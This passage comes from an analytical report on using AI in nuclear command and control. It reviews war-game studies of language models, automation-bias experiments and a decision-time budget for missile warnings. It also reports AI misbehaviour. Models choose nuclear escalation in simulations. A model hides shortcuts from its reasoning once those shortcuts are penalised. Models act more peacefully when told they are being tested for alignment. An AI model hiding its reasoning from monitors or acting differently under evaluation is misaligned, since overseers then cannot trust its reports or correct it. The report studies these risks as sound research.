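The demands on alert levels and launch on warning would help with this, because they reduce the harm a false alarm can do whatever its source. Some invented figures show how. Suppose a country has 0.1 false alarms a year, officers fail to dismiss 1 in 1,000 of them, and a leader who receives one of those launches before any warhead lands 1 time in 10. The yearly chance of a mistaken launch is then:

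0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

If officers came to trust AI too much and failed to dismiss 1 false alarm in 100, the chance would rise to 1 in 10,000. A successful moratorium would prevent that increase. But suppose the country let its officers use AI and also changed its forces and plans so that a leader would launch before impact only 1 time in 1,000. The chance would then fall to 1 in 1,000,000, lower than before officers used AI.

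The change in posture has such a large effect here because the example assumes it works. A leader might abandon the policy in a crisis, and a country that keeps many missiles in silos may fear losing them if it waits. Returning forces to full alert could also look like preparation for an attack. Still, these measures would have helped in 1979 and 1983, when no deep learning was involved, and they do not require anyone to explain how a neural network works.

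Lower alert levels are another way to get the extra decision time that supporters of AI hope for. In a report on an earlier workshop, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) pointed out that nobody had tested the expected benefits of AI in NC3 against alternatives that might achieve much the same with less risk. Lower alert levels are an obvious alternative to compare.

The obstacle is political. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, New START, expired in February 2026. A few months later, the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row. Kimball reports that the five nuclear-weapon states had removed from the draft any commitment to begin disarmament negotiations. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House would therefore start with AI in nuclear systems. Their *Emerging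 Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that states may find it easier to cooperate on this than on other nuclear or AI questions. The researchers are looking for measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept.

The signatories did not make limits on AI conditional on disarmament, so governments could adopt one part of the declaration without the rest. In a commentary that Clarke quotes, Gryazin of the ELN called the declaration a useful starting point whose value would depend on whether governments turned its principles into rules and developers made the relevant systems transparent.

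### Comparison with a moratorium

These proposals differ from Saltini's November 2023 moratorium in what they restrict and in how much they depend on other states.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Who must act | Could one state act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 moratorium | High-risk models in the most sensitive parts of NC3 | The five nuclear-weapon states | Yes, but Saltini proposed a joint pause |
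| Nuclear Threat Initiative: fail-safe reviews | Nothing directly; reviewers examine NC3 and related systems | Every nuclear-armed state | Yes |
| Kimball: firebreaks | Automatic steps towards nuclear use; AI in nuclear targeting | Nuclear-armed states, together or by binding agreement | Yes, within its own systems |
| Federation of American Scientists: policy options | AI launch authority; unapproved moves into sensitive roles | Mainly the US government, with AI companies | Yes, apart from international norms |
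| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly: Rome Declaration | "Reckless" uses of AI, nuclear arsenals and frontier AI development | Nuclear-armed states, other governments and AI companies | Only in part, for example by lowering alert levels |

The fail-safe review covers the most systems and prohibits the least, while a moratorium does the opposite, so the two would work well together. A government could use a review to find out where it uses AI, which it must know before it can pause the riskiest uses. A pause would keep the most worrying models out of service while reviewers studied them. Otherwise, officers might rely on a faulty model throughout the review.

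A government can more easily act alone when it gives up little military advantage by doing so. An American review would make a mistaken American launch less likely even if Russia and China did nothing, and both would benefit too. A government that gave up a useful model on its own might worry more about falling behind. But Kimball's limit on targeting would also take away a tool that some commanders want, and a review team might recommend switching off such a tool.

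A state that acts alone also remains exposed to other countries' mistakes. Its own review, however good, cannot prevent a foreign warning system from falsely reporting that the state has launched an attack. That is a reason to involve all nine nuclear-armed states, as Williams and the signatories of the Rome Declaration would, instead of the five in Saltini's November report.

The proposals differ most on the role of AI companies. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting wanted companies to set voluntary limits, such as refusing to let their models exercise nuclear launch authority. The signatories in Rome wanted developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable if the models break them. Kimball accepts that company leaders have a moral responsibility but does not think anyone can count on them, and cites a July 2026 ELN commentary by Oliver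 Meier on the subject. Kimball wants legislation and international agreements instead.

Unlike treaty negotiators, companies can restrict a model's use by contract before a military customer installs it. But a government can choose another supplier, and a company may not know how a customer uses its software in classified work. A contract that only prohibits giving the model launch authority would also not cover the intelligence summary described at the start of this section.

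## What tests show about error, opacity and escalation

The main experiment cited in Saltini's 2025 brief used models from 2023. Researchers have since tested much newer LLMs in simulated crises, and the results support some of the brief's technical claims better than others. All of these experiments concern LLMs that give advice or play a leader, and none tests a network that detects missiles.

### Why LLMs still state falsehoods

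An LLM learns a fact best when the fact appears many times in its training text. If a fact appears once or never, the model can still produce a sentence that reads like any other, with a plausible date or missile range.

Later stages of training can make this worse. Developers often grade a model's answers and adjust its weights to raise the score. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn nothing. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing, so training teaches it to guess. If developers deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would lower the score by 0.4 points on average (0.3 − 0.7). An armed force that wanted answers only when the model was at least 90% likely to be right would have to deduct nine points for each mistake.

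Saltini attributes hallucinations to the statistical nature of LLMs. That explains why some errors remain, but developers' choices also affect how many there are. Models hallucinate less than they did in 2023, partly because many can now look things up before answering.

Published hallucination rates depend heavily on the test and how it is scored. If a model declines to answer 50 of 100 questions and gets 10 of the rest wrong, its error rate is 10% of all the questions but 20% of those it answered. The questions it declined may also be the ones an officer most needed answered. A low error rate on short questions about public facts is weak evidence of how well a model would summarise forty conflicting secret reports.

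Forecasts made during a simulated crisis come closer to the task. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three LLMs lead rival nuclear powers and predict each other's next move every turn, then compared the predictions with what happened. On an escalation ladder that ends at 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 149. These averages are fairly good, but some of the largest errors came at the moments that decided games. In one game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint over 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack on the last turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign.

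An average error rate can hide this kind of failure because most of the cases it covers are ordinary. Suppose a test has 9,990 familiar questions and 10 about events unlike anything in the training data, such as a large missile attack. A model that gets 1% of the familiar questions and half of the unfamiliar ones wrong has an overall error rate of 1.05%. If its developers halve the errors on the familiar questions, the overall rate falls to 0.55%, although the model is no better at the unfamiliar ones.

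### The same question, five times

Most questions about nuclear strategy have no known right answer, but testers can check whether a model gives the same answer each time. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put every question to eight LLMs five times and collected about 380,000 answers. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has developed LLM-based decision systems for the US government. Two specialists in international relations wrote the 151 scenarios. In the 76 that concern escalation, the model recommends one of five responses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

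All five answers matched on 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four matched on 67%. These figures give a rough minimum for the error rate. Assume that each prompt has one best answer and that the model's most common answer is always the best one. One answer in five is then wrong on 24% of prompts, and at least two in five are wrong on the remaining 33%:

(24% × 1/5) + (33% × 2/5) ≈ 18%.

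Even if the most common answer to each prompt is assumed to be correct, almost a fifth of the recommendations would be wrong. The real figure could be higher, because the most common answer may itself be a mistake, or lower, because two options may be equally reasonable. The latter explanation is less convincing for the 24% of prompts on which a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others.

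Some of this variation comes from the test's settings. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and used a fairly high "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A military user could lower the temperature to get steadier answers, but they would not necessarily be better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the same answer five times on 72% of the escalation prompts, the highest share of any model, and also recommended nuclear use most often.

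### Whether interpretability costs performance

Mechanistic interpretability, the method Saltini names, does not reduce the accuracy of the model that people use. Researchers record the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it runs. They then train a second, simpler network to break those numbers down into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a place name or a hostile tone. To find out whether a feature matters, they strengthen or suppress it in an experiment and see whether the model's answer changes.

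The simpler network reproduces only part of what the original does. Researchers might find a feature for missile launches and miss several others that contributed to a warning. A government that insisted on using only computations its engineers understood would have to run the simpler network and accept worse results. Full transparency therefore reduces performance, but researchers can partly explain the original network without that loss, which could help engineers find faults before a system enters service.

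Researchers can also get a useful explanation of a model's answers without examining its internals, by varying the facts in a question and recording how the answer changes. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to order a full-scale war. The questions covered all 32 combinations of five facts, including a high or low chance of success and high or low civilian casualties. Each model answered every question ten times. The chance of success was the most influential fact for 17 of the 20 models.

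It was also unstable. Chupilkin repeated the experiment with one extra sentence in the prompt, "You are tested for alignment with human values". Civilian casualties then had the largest influence on 12 models, and the chance of success on only eight. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and to public support for the war. The weight they gave to civilian casualties did not clearly increase. An engineer who had documented a model's priorities in one version of the experiment would have described them wrongly for the other.

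### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many recent LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text were a faithful record, an officer could read it to see how the model reached its answer, and much of Saltini's objection about opacity would no longer apply.

A model's reasoning seems to affect its answer. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had LLMs advise a fictional nuclear power in the last round of a board game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. In one version, where the nuclear power was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear attack in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when given the same English prompt but told to reason in Japanese.

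Without any instruction about language, the model launched in 12 of 30 English runs. Its reasoning contained moral terms such as "genocide" or "civilians" in 13 of the 30 runs, and it launched in only one of those, compared with 11 of the 17 runs without such terms. Touchent chose the list of terms after reading the responses and does not claim that the moral language caused the restraint. Still, someone who read the reasoning would have had a good idea of whether the model would launch.

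But reasoning can influence an answer and still leave out something important. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved a great deal. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

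A well-meaning defence ministry could cause the same problem. If it trained a model to give officers short, confident explanations, the model might learn to leave out uncertainties without becoming any more accurate.

Payne tried to tie reasons to decisions by making each model write an assessment and a forecast before it chose an action. The program fed both texts into the next step so that the model could not invent its reasons afterwards. Even so, in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately but kept holding back. Written reasoning is probably most useful to an officer as a list of statements to check against the original reports.

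### The simulation cited in the 2025 brief

Saltini's main evidence on escalation comes from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, one LLM controlled eight fictional countries, loosely modelled on real ones, for 14 days. Every day, the LLM wrote private reasoning for each country and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. Another LLM summarised the consequences. The researchers ran five models ten times in each of three starting situations: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack.

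The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in one day. The models differed much more in their use of nuclear weapons.

| Model | Trained to follow instructions and avoid harm | Nuclear attacks as a share of all actions |
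|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | Yes | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 0.13–0.21% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Yes | 0.14–0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | No | 6.7–7.1% |

As an example of misalignment, the brief quotes a model output that justified a nuclear attack by citing a desire for peace. The output came from GPT-4-Base, which was trained to predict text but had no further training to make it helpful or safe. Saltini does not mention the lack of safety training. Rivera and colleagues warned that the model did not represent those in production. Its other recorded reasons include the opening text of *Star Wars* and a line that reads "blahblah blahblah blah". Rivera and colleagues also cautioned that a stated reason is probably a prediction of likely text and not an accurate account of why the model acted.

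GPT-3.5 is better evidence for the brief's argument because it had safety training and still launched roughly one nuclear attack per simulation. These attacks were a tiny share of its actions, but each simulation involved hundreds of actions, since eight countries each took several a day for two weeks.

### Newer models in simulated crises

Payne, who works at King's College London, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. He based the two fictional states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it intended to do, but did not have to follow through.

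In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use. The figure also counts higher rungs, such as threatening a strategic strike, so it may include games in which neither side used a nuclear weapon. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung, but a rule that simulated accidents raised that choice to the top rung. No model made a concession, although eight of the options involved one.

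GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The result is still worrying for anyone who would use such a model in a nuclear crisis, where there is nearly always a deadline.

Jensen and colleagues found much more restraint. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Three of the studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results:

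| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a single question | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state against another LLM | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Choose the last move of a board game | 93–100% of runs |

Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average. A model that chose nuclear use in 2% of its decisions, independently each time, would do so at least once in 27% of games of that length. A rate that seems low for a single answer could therefore be too high if staff consult the model many times in a crisis.

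The rules of the games explain more of the escalation. In Payne's game, the side that acts more aggressively gains territory, and it wins if its lead is large enough. Touchent deliberately made launching the best move. It guaranteed victory, the opponent could not retaliate, and the prompt did not mention casualties. Both experiments measure whether a model holds back when aggression helps it win, but a leader facing another nuclear power is not usually in that situation.

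The rules did not determine the results, however. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time it played another model, largely because it would not escalate. In Touchent's English runs, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, but it launched in 90% of runs when its side was losing.

### Comparison with human experts

A model's tendency to escalate is a stronger argument against using it if human advisers would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same war game to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three LLMs. The players advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They could recommend diplomacy, sanctions, cyberattacks or conventional strikes, but the game had no nuclear options.

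GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. The LLMs were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let an AI weapon select targets.

One result suggests a problem with war gaming, a use of LLMs that Saltini accepts. Lamparth and colleagues had each LLM simulate the discussion within a team. The simulated players hardly disagreed, and describing all of them as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices. Officers who trained against such opponents would get little practice at dealing with people who think differently.

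These models are now old, and the newer studies have no human players. Payne can show that GPT-5.2 escalates under a deadline, but not that a team of officials in the same game would have escalated less. Jensen and colleagues recommend putting their scenarios to experts, who may disagree sharply among themselves.

### Prompts, safety training and stakes

Critics of this research have argued that users can easily correct the behaviour it describes. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful version of Rivera's simulation with a small model, Mistral 7B. Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict LLMs in national security were premature.

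The experiment shows that escalation in such games is not a fixed property of the model, but it is much weaker evidence of safety. Elbaum and Panter ran each version ten times, and ten games without a nuclear attack are consistent with a true attack rate as high as one game in four. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored well.

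If a short instruction can make a model less likely to launch, another can make it more likely to, perhaps by accident. Touchent's instruction to reason in English mentioned neither war nor winning, yet it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate from 40% to 93%. Results also varied unpredictably between languages. When Gemini 3.1 Pro's side was winning, Japanese prompts lowered its launch rate from 53% to 13%, but French and Portuguese prompts raised it to 100%.

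Prompt changes do not always matter so much. Rivera and colleagues tried seven changes to their prompt, and none significantly changed the average escalation score of the three models they retested. But it is hard for a military user to know beforehand which changes will matter.

The objection about untuned models justifies dismissing the GPT-4-Base results, but it is weaker against the later studies, which used commercial models that developers had trained to avoid harm. Payne suggests that this training raises the threshold for escalation without ruling it out, which would fit GPT-5.2's change in behavior under a deadline. He cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data and methods.

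The objection that nothing is at stake in a game is harder to answer. A model might launch a nuclear attack in a board game but refuse to recommend one to a real government. Touchent used a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. That suggests games can make models look more dangerous than they would be in use.

Chupilkin's experiment suggests the opposite. The sentence about an alignment test reduced the average willingness to start a war from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100, and all 20 models became less willing. A model that recognises a safety test may therefore look more peaceful than it would be in service. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were being deceptive, since the sentence may simply have indicated which values to apply. In Rivera's simulation, telling the models that nothing they did would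 affect real people made no significant difference to their average score. Testers cannot correct for artificial conditions without knowing whether those conditions make models look more or less aggressive.

### Which technical claims hold up

The claim that LLMs tend to escalate is too general. Recent models seldom recommend nuclear use when asked a single question that offers peaceful options, and the same model can be passive in one game and ruthless in another. Saltini's claim of a trade-off between interpretability and performance is also too broad, and should cover only models that are transparent throughout.

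The evidence better supports a point that Saltini makes only in a note, that it is difficult to predict how a model will act in situations outside its training data. Adding a deadline, changing the language or including one sentence about testing changed what recent models did. This unpredictability is a stronger reason for caution than a general tendency to escalate, because developers could train that tendency away and still not know how the model would behave in a real crisis. The objection to opacity also still applies to advice given under time pressure, since neither interpretability research nor written reasoning fully explains to an officer where the advice came from.

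The experiments provide almost no evidence for or against the argument about early warning. They use no satellite or radar data and do not measure how often a network would mistake something harmless for a missile. They also do not test an LLM on classified intelligence reports, where an invented sentence might do the most damage. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret.

Jensen and colleagues point out that a military system with its own instructions, documents and tools could behave quite differently from the commercial model inside it. A government could easily repeat their basic check on its own system by asking it the same question several times. If the system sometimes recommended a nuclear threat and sometimes recommended restraint, officials would know not to rely on any single answer.

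## How people use AI advice, and whether it gives them more time

Officers may rely on a model they know to be inconsistent, or ignore one that has proved reliable. The ELN papers treat the first mistake as the greater concern and warn that AI could leave people less time to catch it. Supporters of careful use hope that faster analysis will give leaders more time to think. Researchers have tested how much people trust AI advice, but claims about whether it gives them more time still rest mostly on reasoning rather than tests.

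### The tabletop exercises of 2023

At the second workshop for Saltini's 2023 report, experts from all five nuclear-weapon states, some of them from industry, played two tabletop exercises. They explored how a crisis might escalate or calm down if they believed that an adversary had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. Saltini made five observations:

- AI adds to the flow of data, and leaders may fall back on simpler inputs in a crisis. Many players chose traditional systems over AI, for data analysis as well as early warning.
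- Trust in AI advice seemed to depend on whether it matched what people already believed. Someone who already leaned towards aggression would find aggressive advice easier to accept.
- Some players, notably younger ones, seemed predisposed to trust AI output.
- People can often tell whether an AI system was reliable only after the crisis, so players wanted to understand its logic.
- Players wanted separate warning systems that did not all use the same AI data.

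Saltini does not report how many people played, what the AI told them or how often they followed it, so the exercises can show that informed people sometimes react in these ways, but not how often. The remark about younger players is especially hard to interpret because they may also have been more junior, or more likely to work for technology companies, and either difference could explain their trust. The last two observations are closer to recommendations than to findings about behaviour.

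Many of these experts preferred traditional systems and did not use the AI when they had the choice, which is some evidence against a simple fear that people will defer to machines. They were at a workshop on the risks of AI in nuclear systems, so they may have been warier than serving officers, who would have trained on the system and might have no older one to use instead. But if officers do set the AI aside in a crisis, they will not benefit from its speed and accuracy when they need them most.

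### Trust that follows belief

Pogrebna and Paul looked more closely at the link between trust and prior belief. Their participants came from the ELN's network for younger professionals and included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Each group played the same fictional nuclear crisis three times on a prototype simulator. In the first round, they had only diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussion. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption. The third kept these and added automatic warnings about where bias might affect the group's thinking, but the warnings did not recommend a decision.

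When the simulator's AI agreed with a group, members treated its output as support for their view. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. When the AI disagreed, they tended to set its output aside, and few groups asked about the model's assumptions or the limits of its data.

An invented example shows the problem with this habit. Suppose a group judges alarms correctly 70% of the time, an AI does so 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 62% of alarms and be right about 90% of the time when they do, so the group's extra confidence is justified. On the other 38%, the group will be right only 37% of the time. If it always keeps its own view, it will still be right on just 70% of all alarms, the same as without the AI. The extra confidence is also less justified if the AI relies on the same assumptions as the group, or if it is an LLM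 that tends to agree with its users.

Reassuring output can also be dangerous. One participant suggested that leaders might be tempted to act more boldly if AI predicted a low risk of conflict.

The workshop is weaker evidence on whether the automatic warnings help. Every group played the three rounds in the same order, so practice could explain any improvement. Pogrebna and Paul also publish no outcomes for the rounds, and much of their report concerns how participants thought real leaders would behave.

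### Experiments on over-trust and distrust

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each was friendly or hostile. For most aircraft, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

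People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate AI background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about the technology. However, changing an answer was often right, so these rates are better evidence of how readily each group follows AI advice than of whether it relies on AI too much.

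Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the trials that included it, and the comparison group in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly an adviser had been tested than to whether it was human.

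Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust much more common than over-trust. Their own totals suggest that the real rate of distrust could be much lower. Each cadet saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so about 524 trials should have included AI advice of any kind (236 × 5 × 4/9). Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to have included trials in which correct advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept that answer had not rejected the advice.

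The comparison has other weaknesses. The public took the survey three years before the cadets, and the cadets' training may not explain the difference. The experiment also could not measure whether people fail to act when a system raises no alarm, which in early warning would mean a missed attack.

Other research with military personnel found distrust of AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that armed forces use in targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap.

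Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, says the team found no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. One difficulty is that strike decisions, unlike the aircraft pictures, have no agreed right answer. Participants trusted the AI less than they trusted officers, but they could still have trusted both too much. Explanations that make people more willing to follow an AI improve decisions only if the AI is right.

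The experiment that most closely resembles a nuclear warning comes from Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*. Tao asked 113 people to respond to five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some participants also had an AI adviser, whose output Tao had written. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the last, the indicators did not look alarming, but the AI adviser's output showed a 67% risk of attack and recommended a strike.

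| What participants had seen before the last crisis | Share who launched a nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI advice that had seemed reliable | 31.4% |
| AI advice that had clearly failed once | 9.1% |

The percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people. If those were the group sizes, the main result is based on a comparison of 11 launches with three. Most participants had no relevant expertise. Tao also had no group that received the same advice from a person, so participants may have been deferring to advice in general rather than to AI in particular.

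Tao recommends showing operators such failures in training. That seems sensible, but the experiment tested this only when the AI was wrong. People who had seen it fail might also have ignored a correct warning, which would replace automation bias with a trust gap. A fuller test would add a crisis in which the AI was right and the other evidence was unclear.

### Why the experiments disagree

The Israeli personnel and Tao's participants had different things to fear. Someone who wrongly rejects a proposed target loses a chance to attack it, while someone who wrongly approves it may kill civilians. In a nuclear crisis, a leader who rejects a true warning may lose part of the country's forces, or its capital. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop thought leaders would worry more about failing to respond to a real attack than about responding to a false alarm. The reluctance in the targeting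 study may therefore not carry over to early warning.

Checking was also hard in Tao's experiment because participants had only about four seconds for each indicator. The AI had built up a good record too, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is a particular problem for early warning, where a good system might run for years without an obvious mistake.

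Fear of attack can also make people disregard a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Tao's participants erred by following the machine and the Vincennes crew by ignoring it, but both errors led to an attack. Measuring average trust in AI would miss this pattern. A more useful study would test whether people under threat believe alarming output more readily than reassuring output.

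### Simulated crises

These experiments used simple pictures and short reports. Generative AI could present a forecast much more vividly, with animated missile tracks or an invented account of what enemy leaders are discussing. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop noted that graphs, sliders and confidence intervals made output seem credible even when its logic was unclear. A realistic simulation might have a stronger effect.

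Suppose a planning staff runs 100 simulations of a crisis and 60 end in nuclear war. That result depends on the model and the rules of the simulation, as it did in Payne's games, so the real chance of war may be different. But people tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily picture it, and staff who have watched the same escalation dozens of times may begin to treat it as the normal course of a crisis.

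Vivid forecasts could also affect the other side. If a simulation persuades one country to disperse its bombers as a precaution, its rival's system may classify the move as preparation for an attack and recommend a precaution in return. The rival's response would then appear to the first country's system to confirm its forecast, even though the forecast had helped to cause that response.

The same software could make leaders less certain if staff used it to look for innocent explanations for what they were seeing. Pogrebna and Paul think well-designed tools could introduce counterfactuals and make groups state their assumptions. Their workshop did not measure whether these uses would outweigh the effect of a convincing picture of war.

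### A time budget for a missile warning

Faster analysis gives a leader more time only if the deadline stays the same. The time budget below starts from 25 minutes' warning, the low end of the range the National Security Archive gives for American satellites during the Cold War. All the other figures are invented because published accounts of a leader's decision time tend to be vague.

Suppose a country wants to be able to launch before the first warhead lands. Radar takes 6 minutes to confirm the satellite warning, and officers need 4 minutes to analyse the data and 3 to brief the leader. Sending the order and launching takes another 5. The time left for the leader's decision is:

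25 − 6 − 4 − 3 − 5 = 7 minutes.

An AI system that cut the analysis from four minutes to one would increase this to 10 minutes. It could not shorten the wait for radar, because the missiles must first rise above the horizon.

| Situation | Minutes available | Radar | Analysis and checking | Briefing | Order and launch | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
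| AI, same deadline | 25 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| AI, with two minutes of checking | 25 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| AI, deadline five minutes earlier | 20 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Missile from a nearby submarine, no AI | 12 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | None (2 minutes short) |
| Missile from a nearby submarine, AI | 12 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Checking an AI's advice uses up some of the time the AI saves. In a 2024 war game about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Careful leaders should do this, but a system that needs a lot of checking may save no time.

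The deadline could move earlier because commanders who know that the analysis takes one minute may plan to launch sooner, to protect more of their missiles. A rival that expects a faster response may also move its own missiles closer so that they arrive sooner. In this example, the leader still gains time if the deadline moves by less than three minutes, and loses time if it moves by more.

The submarine case is more troubling. Without AI, the country cannot launch before impact, so the leader has to wait and find out whether the attack is real. With AI, the leader has one minute to launch on a warning. That minute could be worse than none, because the leader could use it to start a nuclear war by mistake. The speed of the analysis matters much less for a leader who intends to wait for impact anyway, because that leader does not face this deadline.

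### How armed forces use the time they save

In conventional war, armed forces have used AI largely to act faster. Kahn and colleagues describe the American Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets. A unit of 20 people using it performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, the system reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days. This helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period.

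Shereshevsky describes a similar effect on restraint. Human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. An army that once lacked the means to attack every lawful target might now do so. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument. Agahi worries more about verification, and cites the strike of 28 February 2026 on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. A faster process leaves fewer chances to notice faulty intelligence, though faulty intelligence can lead to such a strike even without AI.

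Lessons from an air campaign apply only partly to nuclear warning, because attackers who strike sooner may destroy more targets, whereas a leader facing a possible missile attack gains little by responding before the last safe moment. They apply better to the conventional war that might come first. If both sides fight that war as fast as their software allows, leaders may already be struggling to keep up when a nuclear warning arrives. Saltini's 2023 report includes this fear, and Chinese analysts in its survey list shorter decision time among the risks of AI in NC3.

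*Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a paper for a June conference, goes further and argues that AI decision support may bias leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. Pogrebna and Paul's participants thought a dashboard could have a milder effect of this kind, setting the pace of a discussion through the timing of its updates, whatever they contained. A group that turns to the screen whenever a probability rises may feel it has to respond each time.

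A government could protect the time it saves by setting in advance the earliest point when staff may ask the leader for a decision. In the example with AI and an unchanged deadline, the briefing ends after 10 minutes and the leader must decide by minute 20. A rule that nobody may ask for an answer before minute 18 would leave time for new evidence to arrive. Staff might not follow the rule in a real crisis, because commanders who feared losing their missiles would press for an earlier answer.

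### What a human in the loop secures

A rule that a person must approve every launch prevents software from starting a nuclear war on its own. It also makes someone answerable for the decision and leaves a chance that this person will refuse. But that chance may be small if everything the person knows about the attack comes from the software. Petrov could doubt the Soviet alarm of 1983 because he had reasons from outside the satellite system. An officer who sees only an AI's summary of the satellite and radar data has no such reasons, even with full authority to reject the summary.

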